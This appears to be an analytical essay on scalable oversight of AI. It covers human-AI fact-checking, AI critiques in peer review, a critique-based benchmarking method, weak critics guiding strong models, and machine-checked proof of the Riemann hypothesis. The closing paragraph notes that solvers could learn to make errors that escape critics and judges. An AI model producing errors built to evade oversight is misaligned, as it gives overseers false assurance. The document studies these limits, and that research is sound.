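Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), also from Google DeepMind, measured this risk in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Raters judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies was factually accurate. An AI rater that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time. Individual human raters, recruited online and not chosen for skill at fact-checking, were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of several raters was right 80.6% of the time.

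The AI rater judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgments that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI rater raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested nine kinds of help on the sentences that went to people. Only one, which showed search results and quotations without any reasoning or verdict, significantly improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3% for individual raters. People with this evidence were right 79.3% of the time when the AI rater's hidden verdict was right, compared with 71.3% without help, and they did no worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong.

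Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised human accuracy to about 85% when the verdict was right but significantly lowered it when the verdict was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Critiques usually consist of reasoning and a verdict, so they may have the same problem. Showing raters two opposing arguments avoided over-reliance but did not help them either.

The combined system reached 91.3% when the human raters were given evidence, up from 89.3% without it. Some of the increase may have come from practice, because the unassisted ratings came from an earlier round. In a later round, the combined system reached 90.3% without assistance for the raters. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were alone. The best form of help evidently depends on the raters' skill, so a developer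 would have to keep testing which form works best.

Peer review shows some of the same problems. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to establish anything, but one would expect this pattern if the critique had anchored their ratings. Reviewers who have all read the same critique are not giving independent opinions. The AI also assessed its own critique and found no faults in it. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a much larger trial at the AAAI-26 conference, where participants valued the thoroughness of AI reviews but complained of nitpicking and factual errors, and worried that the reviews could mislead decision-makers.

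### Asking people to rule on one claim

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, ICML 2026) proposes a narrower role for people. Its method, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, compares models on questions without an answer key. An answer stands unless a critic claims to have found an error and the claim is upheld in adjudication.

The critic has to support its claim with a witness, which is evidence of an error that someone can check by reading only a small part of the answer. A witness might be a counterexample, a failing test or two lines that contradict each other. For example, θ = 0 is a witness against the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), because the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. A person can confirm this without solving the original problem.

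| Claim | What the critic must show | If the claim succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | The answer contains a specific error | The solver loses |
| Obscurity | Missing or unclear steps make the answer impossible to check with reasonable effort | The solver loses |
| Ill-posedness | The question is ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete | The question is dropped |

The obscurity claim matters for oversight because it makes the solver responsible for being understandable. Without it, a solver could win by writing something nobody can follow.

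The procedure has four steps:

1. A model writes a question and its own answer. All the other models look for faults in both, and a single successful objection removes the question.
2. Another model answers the question. The question's author either accepts the answer or submits a critique.
3. The author and the solver debate the critique for up to five turns each.
4. The models not involved in the dispute judge the claim. If they all agree, their ruling stands. Otherwise a person decides after reading the claim, the witness and the debate. If the person cannot decide, the result does not count.

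Marro and colleagues ran this with eight models across 44 areas of mathematics. One answer, about a class of operators in infinite-dimensional spaces, defined the "trace norm" as the square root of the sum of the squares of certain numbers. The critic objected that the trace norm is the sum of their absolute values. This is easy to check against the definition, and the solver conceded. Five of the six judges upheld the critic's claim. The sixth, GPT-3.5 Turbo, ruled for the solver, even though it called the critique valid in its explanation. Because the judges disagreed, a person had to decide whether the claim was correct.

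The critics objected to 618 answers, but the judges sent people only 44 claims about those answers. Including preliminary experiments and disputes over questions, people ruled on 186 claims in about 90 hours, or roughly 29 minutes each. QEDBench's experts needed about 45 minutes to mark an entire proof. The method saved human time mainly by referring few claims to people, rather than by making each claim quick to judge. However, the claims on which models disagree are probably harder than average.

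The resulting ranking of the eight solvers broadly matched their results in human-written mathematics competitions (rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85). This is a fairly easy test because four of the models score between about 82% and 98% on those competitions and the other four score below 30%, so almost any sensible method would separate the two groups.

#### Can a weak model judge a strong model's critique?

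The method assumes that judging a critique is much easier than answering the question. To test this, the researchers treated the verdicts of GPT-5.4, which is stronger than any of the eight models, as the ground truth. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly but matched those verdicts on 95.3% of critiques. If judging critiques is much easier, people might be able to oversee models far more capable than themselves.

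The 95.3% is much less impressive given how many critiques were valid. Of the 618 objections to answers, the judges unanimously upheld 566 and rejected 10. The final tallies imply that people upheld about 27 of the other 42. A judge that upheld every objection without reading it would have matched these rulings about 96% of the time.

GPT-3.5 Turbo may have done little more than give the positive verdict every time. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.976. A judge that always gives the positive verdict and is right 95.3% of the time would have an F1 score of 2 × 0.953 ÷ (1 + 0.953), which is also 0.976. Allowing for rounding, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly gave the negative verdict in at most about 3% of all cases. The figures therefore provide almost no evidence about whether it can recognise a false critique, which is the harder and more important half of the job. Reporting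 Cohen's kappa would have revealed this problem.

Many of the valid critiques were probably easy to judge, too. About 96% of the wrong answers came from the four weaker solvers, judging by GPT-5.4's verdicts and assuming all eight solvers answered similar numbers of questions. Those four tend to make cruder mistakes than frontier models. The judges also read the debate and were told that a concession by the solver confirms the critique, so they could sometimes reach the right verdict from a concession alone, without following any mathematics.

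The experiment uses GPT-5.4 as the ground truth, so a false objection that both models accept counts as a success. It also can't show how a judge would do with solvers stronger than GPT-5.4, where no better model is available to supply the verdicts.

The researchers also replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models, including the weak ones, and the ranking of solvers either stayed the same or had two adjacent solvers swap places. But people had decided at most 44 of the 1,897 results behind the ranking, so replacing them could hardly have changed it. A more demanding test would use equal numbers of real and invented critiques of strong solvers' answers and remove the concessions.

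#### Surviving criticism is different from being correct

A successful witness shows that an answer is wrong, but the lack of one shows only that the critics found no error they could prove. In this experiment, after the initial screening of questions, each answer had only one critic, the question's author, so a wrong answer could go unrefuted because that critic was weak.

GPT-5.4 compared 3,779 pairs of answers that no critic had refuted, each pair answering the same question, and found that the two answers contradicted each other in 160 pairs (4.2%). If it was right, at least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong. The contradiction rate was 15% to 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo and at most 0.4% when both answers came from frontier models. Marro and colleagues take the lower rate among frontier models as a sign that the method misses fewer errors as models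 improve.

Contradictions reveal only some of the errors. Two strong models that make the same mistake will give the same wrong answer, and stronger models tend to make more similar errors. Many of the questions also ask for proofs. Two flawed proofs of a true theorem reach the same conclusion, so they need not contradict each other.

When better critics become available, the method lets researchers run them on the same questions and overturn answers that had survived earlier criticism. Researchers can then revise a benchmark's scores, but the correction is less useful for a medical answer that someone has already acted on.

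### Can a weak critic help a strong solver?

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) have the weaker model write critiques, which the stronger model uses to revise its answers. They argue that a critic can give useful advice, such as to check a boundary case or look for a missing condition, without solving the problem itself.

In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B critiqued the answers of a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, on 60 AIME competition problems. Qwen3-1.7B solved 40.0% of the problems by itself. Qwen3-8B solved 71.7% (43 problems) alone and 75.0% (45 problems) after using the critiques to revise its answers. When Qwen3-8B had two or four tries at each problem, it scored 81.7% with or without critiques.

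The study has no matched retry baseline, because the solver without a critic never revises its answer. Cupiał and colleagues found that retrying alone accounted for roughly half of solvers' gains even with their best critics, so solving two more problems is weak evidence that the critique helped.

In a second experiment, Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, attempted tasks from IFEval, which tests whether a reply follows explicit instructions. Within 16 tries, it succeeded on 77.8% of the tasks without help and on 90.8% with critiques from a model about a quarter of its size. The researchers then gave it deliberately bad critiques, using ones that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one where they could. It still succeeded on 88.0%. Nearly four fifths of the improvement therefore did not require a good critique, and much of it probably came from rereading the instructions.

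Critique quality mattered more on the difficult science questions in GPQA. Phi-4 solved 83.8% of them within 16 tries alone, 90.4% with the weak critic and 83.3% with the bad critiques. On a single try, the weak critic added only 1.5 points, or about three questions. The larger gain at 16 tries is useful only if someone can pick out the right answer from the 16.

Jin and colleagues also trained strong models on the weak critics' advice. They kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct, which they checked against known answers. A supervisor who couldn't judge the answers couldn't apply this filter. On 121 held-out science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% at the best point in training but fell back to 39.3% by the end. Identifying the best point also requires known answers.

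*Generate-Feedback-Refine* (Pan, Phang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of programming, found that weaker models' feedback was sometimes as effective as stronger models'. Feedback and revision consistently improved results on two sets of tasks, but on a third they mainly helped weaker solvers. Code is a favourable case for oversight because a developer can often run the revised program and see whether it works.

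Even if weak critics do help, they provide only limited oversight, because the strong solver decides which advice to follow. If it ignores the critic's mistakes, the result is good, but the solver is then judging the critic. A supervisor who cannot judge the objections would have little way to tell whether the solver was ignoring mistaken ones or correct ones.

### Machine-checked proof

A formal proof avoids the regress in a different way. The program that checks it can be less capable than the model that wrote it, because it only applies fixed rules to each step. The largest example so far is a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. Nobody could read a proof of that length in a day, but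 *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct the next day.

The certification has four parts, each of which rules out a way in which a formal proof can mislead:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully checked that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
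3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement and not a similar-looking one.
4. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The last check protects against a bug in Lean itself, since a false proof would have to get past all the programs. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the results rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a proof that assumes what it is supposed to show.

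Rubinstein ran his checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic coding agent, as did Sutherland (2026) in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The agent only ran the checking programs, which produced the results, so Claude was not judging its own proof, which would have brought back the regress. Anyone can run the programs again without the agent.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far too long for people to inspect, but they can accept it without trusting the AI that wrote it. They need to trust only the statement, the axioms and the checking programs, none of which depends on the model being reliable. Marro and colleagues had argued that using AI to write formal proofs only shifts the problem, because a proof short enough to inspect could have been checked informally, and a longer one forces people to trust the AI. This example shows that the second reason is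 wrong.

#### People still have to check the statement

A checking program can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its authors intended. The Riemann hypothesis is that all zeros of a certain function lie on one line, except for the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. A formal version that omitted the exception would be false. A version with a contradictory assumption would be easy to prove but worthless, and a checking program would still accept the proof because it would be valid.

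The Riemann hypothesis was well protected against this kind of error. People had written its formal statement before the proof existed (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*). The statement is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where other mathematicians could examine it. It is also short, so experts could check it closely even though they could not read the proof. If a model had written both the statement and the proof for a less familiar problem, experts would have had to check the statement from scratch.

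A valid proof may also leave people without an explanation. Rubinstein has been writing a human-readable account with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and reduces the result to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. DeMillo and Lipton think people should believe a theorem only after absorbing it, so by their standard the important work is unfinished. For oversight, though, it is already useful to know that a result is true, and the machine check establishes that.

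The greater limitation is that most work has no formal statement. Nobody can write in Lean what makes an essay fair or medical advice sound. A developer could prove that ordinary software meets its specification, but the specification might leave out something users need. Marro and colleagues note that even in mathematics, formalizing an informal proof can take more effort than writing the original.

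### Does assisted checking extend human judgement?

There is a good case that people can still contribute to oversight when they cannot check every answer. In Saunders and colleagues' study, people found more planted flaws with critiques than without them. In the fact-checking study, people and an AI rater together were more accurate than either alone, although the AI was the better rater overall. The certification of the Riemann hypothesis proof goes furthest, because experts examined one short statement and could then rely on 17 million lines they had not read. In each case, people judged something much smaller than the whole task.

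Those who doubt that this will be enough can point to the remaining errors. In Jain and colleagues' best combined system, about 168 of the 1,918 sentences still had the wrong verdict. The reported accuracies imply that about 125 of those errors, or three quarters, were on sentences where the AI rater was confident, so no person looked at them and better help for human raters would not have fixed them. Critique-Resilient Benchmarking has a similar weakness, because people never see a flaw that the critic misses or a false objection that every judge accepts.

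The sceptics also have a point about evidence. Except where proofs were machine-checked, researchers could tell whether assistance helped or misled people only because they had a trusted answer to compare with. They cannot run the same experiment on work that nobody can judge. Testing weak models or non-experts in place of the human supervisor is informative, but an expert reviewing a much more capable system may fail in ways these substitutes do not.

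Much depends on whether a critic can point to evidence of the errors in difficult work. This is usually possible for a false step in a proof or a bug that makes a test fail, but a business plan that overlooks a better option may contain no false sentence to quote. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that solvers could also learn to make errors that escape this kind of check, in which case the method would give false assurance. Training a solver against critics and judges could encourage such errors, because it rewards an error that nobody can demonstrate as much as a correct answer.
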